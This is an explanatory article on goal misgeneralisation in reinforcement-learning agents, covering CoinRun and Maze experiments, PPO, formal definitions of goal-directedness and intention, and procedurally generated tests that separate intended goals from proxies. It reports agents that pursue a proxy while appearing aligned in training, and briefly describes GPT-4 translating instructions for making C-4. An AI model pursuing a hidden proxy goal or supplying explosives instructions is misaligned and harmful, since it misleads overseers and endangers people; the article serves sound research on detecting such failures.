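# Telling goal-reaching from misleading behaviour in the internal representations of trained agents

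## Agents, internal representations and changed environments

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and pits to collect a coin. Researchers use it to study what artificial agents learn. An agent is a trained system that receives observations and chooses actions. In the usual version, the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, and an agent trained on that version becomes very good at collecting it. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the same agent often runs past it, still avoiding the pits and enemies, and reaches the right-hand end without the coin.

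The coin is the intended goal because it provided the reward in training. The end of the level is a proxy goal, an outcome that coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Competent behaviour that follows a proxy goal is called misleading here because anyone who watched only the training levels would think the agent was pursuing the coin. The term does not imply an intent to deceive. Since watching does not show which goal the agent is pursuing, a natural next step is to examine the numbers its neural network computes between the image and the action. Those numbers might differ between successful and failed attempts, and they might also differ according to which goal the agent is pursuing. Some background on how such agents learn helps distinguish these two possibilities.

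### Reinforcement learning, actor and critic

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (in a video game, usually the current screen), takes an action, and gets a reward, a number that in many games is zero most of the time. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each action. An episode is one attempt at the task, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in it. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, set γ to 0.999 in their game experiments, so a reward of 10 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 9.05. The designer chooses a reward to represent a goal, but the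 training procedure receives only the reward.

Most of the game-playing agents discussed below learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017 that trains two components together. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates, from the same observation, how much reward is still to come. Its estimate sets the standard for judging actions. If the critic predicted 6 and the episode then brought in 10, the actions along the way did better than expected; they have an advantage of about +4, and training makes them more likely. A negative advantage makes an action less likely. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024), in *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, write out the usual estimate of the advantage at step *t*:

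$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{i} (\gamma\lambda)^i \left[ r_{t+i+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+i+1}) - V(s_{t+i}) \right]$$

Here *V* is the critic's estimate and *r* is the reward. Each bracket compares the estimate at one moment with the next reward plus the next estimate. The constant λ, commonly 0.95, gives less weight to errors further ahead.

PPO then changes the actor in small steps. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The actor's objective is the average of

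$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at its common value of 0.2, take an action that had a probability of 0.25. If its advantage is positive, the objective offers nothing for pushing the probability above 0.30 in the current round of updates; if negative, nothing for pushing it below 0.20. This keeps one lucky episode from overturning the whole policy. Two further terms complete the procedure: one trains the critic to match the returns that actually came in, and a small entropy bonus favours policies that keep some probability on several actions, so that the agent goes on trying alternatives.

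### One observation on its way through the network

In agents that see images, the actor and critic usually take the output of a convolutional network as their input. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) lists the size of every layer in a widely used design, so we can follow a single frame through it. For example, a frame from Maze, a game in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, enters as 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers.

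The first layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a 3 × 3 patch of weights for each of the three colours, and at every position the layer computes how strongly the image matches the filter. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, so the layer's 32 filters produce 32 channels. The numbers in these grids are called activations. Because the weights are fixed after training, only the activations change with each observation, so they contain any information the network has about the present situation.

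A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the height and width of the grids. More convolutional layers follow, bringing the total to fifteen, in three groups. The first group outputs 32 channels of 32 × 32 numbers, the second 64 channels of 16 × 16, and the third 64 channels of 8 × 8. Each cell in the third group's output corresponds to an area of 8 × 8 pixels but also draws on much of the surrounding area. A channel that had learned to respond to cheese would hold a high number in the cell where the cheese lies and low numbers elsewhere. A channel could equally have learned to respond to the top right corner, or to some mixture of features that has no name.

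The network then flattens the 64 grids into 4,096 numbers, and another layer reduces these to 256. The actor uses the 256 numbers to compute a score for each of the 15 available actions, then converts the scores into probabilities. The critic computes a single number from the same 256. The actor and critic therefore share nearly the whole network, so information found in the activations of a shared layer may be there because the critic uses it, even if the actor does not.

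A representation is the information about a situation that the activations encode, together with the form in which they encode it. The form can affect how well an agent performs on unfamiliar levels. Trumpp and colleagues replaced the row of 4,096 numbers with 64 numbers, each the average of one channel over its grid. This discards most of the direct record of where things are, but averaging need not erase absolute position, because convolutional layers can pick it up from the edges of the image. Across the games tested, their largest network of this kind scored 17% higher on unfamiliar levels than the ordinary design, with 35% fewer parameters. Trumpp and colleagues suspect the gain comes from a policy that changes less when objects shift a few pixels.

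### Procgen and the generalisation gap

The standard meaning of "unfamiliar levels" comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 games, including CoinRun and Maze, that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In procedural generation, an algorithm builds each level from a random seed, choosing the layout, the artwork, and the positions of objects and enemies. All 16 games give the agent a 64 × 64 colour image and the same 15 actions, so one network design works for all of them.

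The suite was a response to the suspicion that game-playing agents memorise. Cobbe and colleagues illustrated the problem by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began at the first level, and an agent that completed a level moved on to the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

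The standard protocol therefore separates training levels from test levels. Agents train on 500 levels in the hard setting and on 200 in the easy setting, which needs less compute and usually runs for 25 million steps. They are then tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, still uses this split, with levels 0 to 199 for training and an unlimited stream from level 200 onwards for testing. The difference between the training and test scores is the generalisation gap. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000, agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap.

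In Maze, the gap between scores on training and unseen levels can be large. Zisselman and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 mazes for 50 million steps, with eight runs. The agents scored 9.45 out of 10 on the training mazes and 5.78 on unseen ones. The benchmark's baseline for Maze is 5, the score of a policy trained without sight of the screen. On a scale where that baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the agents scored 0.89 on the training mazes and 0.16 on unseen ones.

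Another of the group's experiments suggests that such agents learn routes through individual mazes instead of learning how to solve mazes. The group hid the walls and the cheese, so that an agent with memory could see only its own position. It still solved about 85% of its 128 training mazes, apparently by working out from its movements which maze it was in and then following the route for that maze. On new mazes it did no better than chance. An agent can therefore score highly in training even if its activations encode which maze it is in and little about the way to the cheese.

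In more recent tests, agents trained with plain PPO still do poorly on new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested Heist, a relative of Maze in which the agent must collect keys and open locks to reach a gem. After 25 million steps of training on 200 levels, the agents scored 6.94 on those levels and 3.00 on held-out ones, where random play scored 3.15. Unlike the usual set-up, Keshari's leaves rewards unscaled, which may weaken the agents, but the 2023 runs on Heist gave similar scores of 7.97 on training levels and 2.54 on held-out ones. The problem also occurs in agents that don't learn from reward. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, trained policies to imitate people who could see the whole level. These policies scored close to the maximum on 200 training levels of Maze and Heist, but their scores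 on new levels fell slightly as training went on. Policies trained to imitate people who could see only their immediate surroundings, and so had to explore, did better on new levels.

Changes to PPO training can help too. One weakness is that the critic normally makes a single estimate for situations that look alike but belong to different levels. Suppose the true value is 8 in an easy level and 2 in a hard one, and the critic estimates 5 for both. An action in the easy level that leads to a return of 6 then counts as better than expected, so training reinforces it, even though 6 is below the agent's average there. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the critic the index number of the training level. With better-calibrated feedback in training but no new information for the actor, average normalised return on unseen levels rose by 40.8% across all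 16 games.

Scores also depend on how the tester turns the policy's probabilities into actions. The tester can sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game Miner, with identical networks and levels, Keshari measured 5.93 on held-out levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Whether a trajectory is sorted as a success or a failure therefore depends on the action rule as well as the network.

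### Unseen levels and changed rules

An unseen Procgen level is new only in a limited sense, because the same generator built it under the same rules from a different seed. Training uses *N* levels drawn from a distribution *P* over levels, and the test score estimates the average return over all of *P*. The generalisation gap comes from having only *N* levels to learn from, and it tends to shrink as *N* grows.

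Moving the coin in CoinRun, by contrast, changes the rule that generates the levels. The test levels then come from another distribution, *Q*, and include some that are out-of-distribution, meaning that *P* could never have produced them. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrate the difference. Each is an 8 × 8 grid in which every cell is a wall with probability 0.2, and the agent and the goal object start in random empty cells. In training the goal object is black, red or blue. A new arrangement of walls is another draw from the training generator, but that generator could never produce the green goals that appear in some of the tests.

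More training levels close the first kind of gap but may have no effect on the second. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for that end can take the same path and collect the same reward on every level the original generator can build. Their average return over *P* is then equal, whether *N* is 200 or ten million. Since the reward doesn't distinguish the two policies, which one training produces must depend on something else, such as which feature the network learns more easily. An agent can therefore pass the standard Procgen test with no gap and still be pursuing the wrong goal.

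### Two questions about the activations

Outcome separation is the degree to which an agent's activations differ between trajectories that reach the goal and trajectories that fail. Goal separation is the degree to which the activations show whether the agent is pursuing the intended goal or a proxy. The usual test for both is whether a simple classifier can predict the correct label from the activations, but the two tests use different labels, as the possible cases in CoinRun with a moved coin show.

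| | Agent gets the coin | Agent does not get the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pursues the coin | It heads for the coin and takes it | It heads for the coin and falls into a pit |
| Agent pursues the right-hand end | The coin happens to lie on its path | It runs past the coin to the end |

Outcome separation compares the columns, and goal separation compares the rows. Suppose an agent that always runs for the right-hand end is tested on a hundred levels. In fifty of them the coin lies on the ground along the way, and in the other fifty it sits on a ledge above, so the agent gets the coin only in the first fifty. A channel that registers coins at ground level would separate successes from failures perfectly. But the agent pursued the same proxy in all hundred levels, and the channel carries no information about that. Outcome separation therefore does not imply goal separation. The converse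 fails too, since activations might show plainly that an agent is pursuing the coin without indicating that it is about to misjudge a jump.

The training procedure also gives a reason to expect the agent's internal representations to separate success from failure more readily than pursuit of the coin from pursuit of the end of the level. PPO trains the critic to predict future reward, which directly pushes the shared layers to encode whatever distinguishes promising situations from hopeless ones, at least on levels like those in training. There is no comparable pressure to encode the coin and the end of the level as different things when one always accompanies the other. On those familiar levels, an agent that runs for the end and reaches it also gets the coin, so its trajectory is labelled a success. A classifier trained on such labels can learn to recognise the approach of a pit, but it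 has no examples from which to learn that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

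## When reaching the goal and pursuing the goal come apart

An agent can reach its goal without pursuing it, and it can miss the goal while acting with great skill. Both can happen in Maze when experimenters train a mouse only on mazes with the cheese in the top right corner, then watch it in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere.

| Case | Maze example | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| Successful pursuit | The cheese lies at the lower left, and the mouse goes there and gets it | Success |
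| Coincidental success | The mouse heads for the top right corner, and the cheese lies in a corridor on the way | Success |
| Misleading failure | The cheese lies at the lower left, and the mouse takes the shortest route to the top right corner | Failure |
| Capability failure | The mouse shuttles back and forth in a side passage until time runs out | Failure |

Labelling runs only as successes or failures merges the first two cases into one and the last two into another. A single corner-seeking policy can produce both the coincidental success and the misleading failure, as with the CoinRun agent that always runs to the right-hand end. The scheme is slightly too simple, since a mouse may also reach the cheese by luck, or head for it and get lost.

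An agent can often reach the goal by coincidence. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran the moved-coin test on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and the trained agent got it in 59.13% of them. A scripted player that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the small difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

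A high success rate also does not rule out that an agent is drawn towards something other than its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small text mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

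Whether a maze can expose a corner-seeking mouse depends on the layout. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this exact. Let *R* be the intended goal, *R̃* the proxy, and *V* the expected return of a policy π in a level θ. The level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

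On some levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, as when the cheese sits in the corner. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount *C*. Other policies that are best for the proxy may still do well on the intended goal. For example, if two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, a corner-seeking mouse may happen to take that route.

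### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A misleading failure can look like the result of a badly written reward, but it has a different cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In "goal misgeneralisation", the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data, and the report's example is the agent that ignores a moved coin. A designer who wants the mouse to get the cheese but rewards it for entering the top right corner has misspecified the goal. If the designer instead rewards it for getting the cheese, but always puts the cheese in that corner, the reward is correct and the mouse may still learn to head for the corner rather than the cheese.

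Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish misspecification from misgeneralisation by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward, which an experimenter can check. The behaviour scores highly under misspecification and poorly under misgeneralisation. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system. A low score therefore shows that the agent is not achieving what the training reward specifies, but the reward itself may also be wrong.

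### Agents and devices

To separate a misleading failure from a capability failure, we need to measure whether behaviour is directed at a goal. Langosco and colleagues took their measure from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something mechanically, as we might a falling stone, and explaining it by what it wants, as we might a chess player. In the paper, a "device" is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is one described by the goal it optimises. This sense of "agent" is narrower than the usual one, since a trained network that acts aimlessly may count as a device.

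The definition starts with a set of candidate reward functions. Each reward function *R* gets a prior weight η, and a model of goal pursuit supplies the probability of the trajectory τ if the system were pursuing *R*. The weighted sum is the agent mixture:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$$

The device mixture does the same for a set of fixed rules *d*:

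$$p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the trajectory came from an agent:

$$p(\mathrm{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in the out-of-distribution test environment, its reward is low and the agent mixture gives the policy's trajectories a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does.

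In a gridworld with four possible moves, Orseau and colleagues model a goal-seeker as taking a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, then average over all error rates ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a mouse takes ten steps, each the only best move towards a certain square. Given that goal, the probability of those steps is the integral of (1 − ε)¹⁰, which is 1/11. If there are 200 candidate squares with equal prior weight, this goal alone adds 1/2,200 to the probability of the steps under the agent mixture. Choosing moves at random would produce the same steps with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

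The gridworld devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move. In the version by Orseau and colleagues, each move has a probability of 1/4 when a situation first arises. If the system has made the same response on all *n* earlier occasions, that response has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4) on the next one, so repetitive behaviour soon becomes easy to predict. For a system that ran in circles for 25 steps, the negative log probability, where lower means better predicted, was 18.01 for devices and 37.48 for agents. For a system that went straight to a magenta balloon, it was 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for agents. A mouse that turns left at one junction and right at another that looks the same is hard to describe as a device, but easy to describe as an agent if both turns lead to the same square.

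### The gridworld table

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20 × 20 gridworld, using four kinds of scripted trajectory instead of training a network. The candidate goals were all the accessible squares plus the current intended goal. The in-distribution trajectory takes the shortest path from a random start to the usual goal square. The misgeneralising trajectory takes the shortest path to that same square after the goal has moved. The capability failure imitates a policy that memorised one route. From an unfamiliar start, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the route, which it then follows. The robust trajectory takes the shortest path to the goal wherever the goal is.

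| Trajectory | −log *p*(agent mixture) | −log *p*(device mixture) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from the difference between the other two. For the misgeneralising trajectory the difference is 15.9, so the odds in favour of an agent are e^15.9 to one, or about eight million to one. For the robust trajectory the difference is 20, which gives odds of nearly 500 million to one. Both probabilities are shown as 0.9999 because the table truncates them to four decimal places. For the capability failure, the rounded figures of 72 and 69 give about 0.05, which is consistent with the printed 0.0674.

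In the capability failure, the device mixture does almost exactly as well as uniform guessing, which gives each of the 50 moves probability 1/4 and so has a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device mixture has a lower loss than the agent mixture on these unpredictable moves, but its predictions don't reflect any rule in the behaviour.

The high scores are evidence of goal-directedness, but they don't show which goal the mouse is pursuing. The in-distribution and misgeneralising trajectories come from the same policy, which walks to a fixed square, and they differ only in where the experimenters put the intended goal. Comparing mixtures therefore separates a misleading failure from a capability failure, but only the reward condition separates it from a successful pursuit. Coincidental success passes both checks, so they can flag the policy only if it fails on enough other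 test levels to lower its reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a definition based on low reward leaves open how low the reward must be. The choice of threshold matters for cases like Armstrong and colleagues' agent, whose 59.13% is low compared with a perfect score but slightly higher than the scripted player's 55.50%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure performance by regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. Armstrong and colleagues avoid a threshold by comparing policies, which requires someone to name the proxy goal. Under their definition, the agent acts in training like the best policy for both the intended goal and the proxy. In the test, it still acts like the best policy for the proxy but no longer like the best one for the intended goal.

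Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) propose a rival definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which also requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if tuning it to perform the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. Suppose the mouse's network cannot pick out cheese anywhere but in the corner, and a little tuning doesn't fix this. Langosco and colleagues would still call its skilful walk to the corner goal misgeneralisation, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Neither definition specifies what the activations contain, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does not require an internal representation of a goal.

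### Which goal, and why a proxy at all

The same formalism can be used to ask which goal best explains a trajectory. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that an agent appears to optimise its behavioural objective, and infer a posterior distribution over candidates:

$$\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$$

Suppose a mouse takes ten steps to the top right corner. The first six are also the best moves towards the cheese, and the last four lead away from it. After six steps, the trajectory has probability 1/7 under either goal, so with equal priors the odds are even. After ten steps, its probability is 1/11 if the goal is the corner. If the goal is the cheese, its probability is 1/11 divided by 210, the number of ways to place four errors among ten steps, and by 3⁴, since each error could have been any of three moves. The odds are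 now 17,010 to one in favour of the corner. All of that evidence comes from the moves at and after the decision square, where the two routes divide. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner and the episode ends at the cheese, the odds stay even.

Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust capabilities. Otherwise the agent may only memorise routes, and getting lost in a new maze would then be a capability failure. Their own agents trained on 100,000 levels, far more than in the standard Procgen protocol. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the test.

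The correlation need not be perfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that may stop at any policy within a tolerance ε of the best average return, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. They prove that if distinguishing levels make up at most a fraction ε of training, some policy that meets this standard will pursue the proxy in deployment. With ε at 0.01, one distinguishing level in a hundred may be too few to rule out such a policy. The result does not predict which policy training will find.

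The two conditions are not sufficient either, because an agent that meets both might still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect that the proxies agents pick up will tend to be easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

### Intention as adaptation

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, identify whether an agent intends an outcome by asking what it would do if that outcome were already guaranteed. If Alice's plants were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still have a reason to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. But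 he would have no reason to start the fire if he were guaranteed the insurance money, so he did intend to get the money.

Formally, let π be the policy the agent chose, π̂ an alternative, *U* the agent's utility, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\right]$$

If the outcomes in *Y* are guaranteed, the alternative is at least as good as the original choice, so those outcomes were the original choice's advantage. A further condition excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set of outcomes has the same effect on the comparison. The full definition also links each intended outcome to particular circumstances.

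Experimenters rarely know an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which tests whether the policy changes when the outcome is fixed in the environment. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and departs from the alternative only when doing so gives strictly higher utility.

Ward and colleagues use CoinRun as an example. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level still goes to the end when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Its behaviour does not adapt, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end when a coin is in front of it, and they conclude that it intended to get the coin. The example is looser than the definition, because putting a coin in front of the agent does not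 mean the agent already has it.

A stricter test in Maze would give the mouse the cheese at the start, let the episode continue, and check whether the mouse still walked to the corner. This could distinguish a mouse that pursued the cheese from one that reached it by coincidence, even if their original trajectories were identical, which no calculation on those trajectories alone can do.

### Hard cases for both accounts

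The gridworld calculation was feasible because a 20 × 20 grid has at most 400 possible goal squares, whereas CoinRun has no such short list of goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. One way to model goal pursuit realistically would be to train a new agent on every candidate reward and record its behaviour, but they call this intractable too. If the list of candidates is poor, an agent that competently pursues an unlisted goal may be mistaken for a device. Ward and colleagues need no prior over rewards, but their definition requires checking every minimal set of outcomes, which they concede is infeasible in practice. They also assume that the observer and the agent share the same causal model of the environment.

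Several proxies may also explain the same behaviour equally well. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" both fit what the agent does on ordinary levels. Better mathematics cannot distinguish them on that evidence, but changing the environment can. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". The same test could not distinguish two proxies that predict the same behaviour on both kinds of level.

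This problem arises in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which scores behaviour against a named goal. The score is how much better than random guessing one can predict the actions by assuming that the agent pursues the goal, with the degree of imperfection chosen to fit its behaviour best. If cheese appears to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, a mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. If the cheese were always on the right, "get the cheese" and "go right" would receive the same score.

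In one experiment, the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour also fitted a narrower goal that nobody had set.

An agent whose goal depends on the situation can be mistaken for a device or a capability failure. Orseau and colleagues tested a trajectory that headed for a magenta balloon and then turned away to a green one. When they assumed that each agent has one fixed goal, the negative log probability was 92.1 for agents and 64.5 for devices, which strongly favoured a device. When they allowed the goal to switch along the way, the figure for agents dropped to 30.3, which favoured an agent. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching in their gridworld,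 so a mouse that goes for nearby cheese and otherwise for the corner might count as a capability failure if it changed course within an episode. If it kept to one goal per maze, the comparison of mixtures would still classify it as an agent, and only the posterior would vary from maze to maze. This matters in practice because there is evidence that a single maze-solving network can pursue several goals.

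Ward and colleagues' definition can accommodate some of this, since it lets an agent intend an outcome in one setting and not in another. But the intervention may itself change the goal. When they asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it complied. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the new wording may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Putting cheese in front of a mouse carries the same risk, because it could make the mouse pursue cheese when it had not been doing so in the original run.

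An agent's goal can also differ from the intended one by degree. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were almost always present in these episodes, so shields were valuable. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting more apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and an unconditional preference for shields, and a binary label of "intended" or "proxy" would misdescribe it.

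Behavioural scores depend on which situations the agent meets and which variables the observer thinks to measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggested that reverse-engineering a network might reveal its goals in a way that still holds when the environment changes, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more tractable for the time being. By 2026 Arghal and colleagues were combining the two approaches. They decoded the positions of the agent and the goal from their model's activations, then compared the model's moves with those positions. They could then check a wrong move against where the network represented the goal, as well as where the goal really was.

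## Procedurally generated tests that separate the goal from its proxies

A test can show which goal an agent has learned only if the candidate goals require different actions. The rest of the test should stay familiar to the agent. If experimenters moved the coin in CoinRun and also added a new kind of enemy, an agent that died on the way could have been heading for either the coin or the end of the level. Experimenters therefore usually keep the intended goal and the proxy together in training, separate them in the test, and leave everything else within the agent's ability. Procedural generation makes this easy, because changing one rule in the generator produces thousands of test levels with the same kinds of walls, artwork and hazards as the training levels.

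Such a test raises the share of distinguishing levels from close to 0 in training to as near 1 as possible. Suppose β is the share in deployment, and pursuing the proxy can lower the agent's return by more than *C* on each of those levels. By the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a policy accepted in training may then fall short of the best possible return by more than β × *C*. With β at 0.9 and *C* at 0.5, the shortfall could be more than 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

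### Four environments from 2022

Langosco and colleagues applied this design to modified Procgen games. They trained each agent with PPO, usually for 200 million steps, and then tested it without further training on levels generated under a changed rule.

| Environment | Training rule | Test rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end, next to a wall | The coin is in a random accessible place | The agent generally runs past the coin to the end |
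| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | The mouse goes to the corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow diagonal line is in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line are in random places | The mouse chooses the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects surplus keys before opening the last chest |

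In CoinRun and in the maze with cheese, an object competes with a direction or a place. In the third environment, the line can be anywhere, so the mouse has to recognise it. The test then offers a yellow gem, which matches the training line in colour, and a red diagonal line, which matches it in shape. Langosco and colleagues left out runs in which the mouse had to cross the red line to reach the gem, and the 89% is based on the remaining 102 runs. Chance variation between mazes alone would put the true rate somewhere between about 82% and 94%. Choosing the gem counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant lines, because the training reward fits "go to yellow things" and "go to diagonal lines" equally well.

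Keys and Chests is an adaptation of Heist in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up a key each time. In a training level with three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can use every key to earn a reward. In a test level with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward and so reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't report how often it occurred.

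Unlike the end of the level in CoinRun, keys were never a perfect proxy, since a key earns nothing until the agent takes it to a chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they appear more often than rewards do. Because the agent needs keys to reach the intended goal, a single choice of route can't show which of the two it is pursuing. An observer has to check whether the agent keeps collecting keys after it has enough.

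### Accidental success and rare counterexamples

An agent that ignores a displaced coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by measuring the rate at which an agent would capture an invisible coin, which gives a baseline for a policy that misgeneralises completely. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level misgeneralised less often than such a policy would. The coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, although the typical agent appeared to ignore it. The scripted player in Armstrong and colleagues' test serves a similar purpose.

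Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved goal generalisation, and higher percentages helped further. If these agents trained on the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

An agent that ignored coins would have lost little reward in training. If it still ran into half of the displaced coins, it would miss a reward of 10 in 1% of levels, which would lower its average score by 0.1. Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, training that stops within 1% of the best return can still produce such a policy, but in CoinRun it mostly did not. The agents had met displaced coins before the test, so the experiment shows that rare counterexamples can teach an agent the intended goal. It does not show whether an agent could work out the goal without them.

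The corresponding experiment in Maze gave a more gradual result. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top right corner during training, and varied the side of that region from 1 to 16 squares. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. On the full 25 × 25 grid, a 5 × 5 region covers 4% of the area and a 15 × 15 region 36%.

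The two experiments vary different things, so their percentages are not comparable, but the placement of the objects suggests why the wider region helped less. A displaced coin could be far from the end of the level, whereas cheese in a 5 × 5 region is always near the corner, so a mouse can head for the corner first and look for the cheese there. In a statistical analysis of one of these mice, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner point out that during training the routes to the cheese and the corner almost always split inside the 5 × 5 region, so the mouse gets little practice choosing the cheese over the corner except at close range.

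### Decision squares

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies how a mouse chooses between the cheese and the top right corner of a maze, using decision squares, where the routes to the two divide. Procgen mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares, and the position of a decision square is unambiguous.

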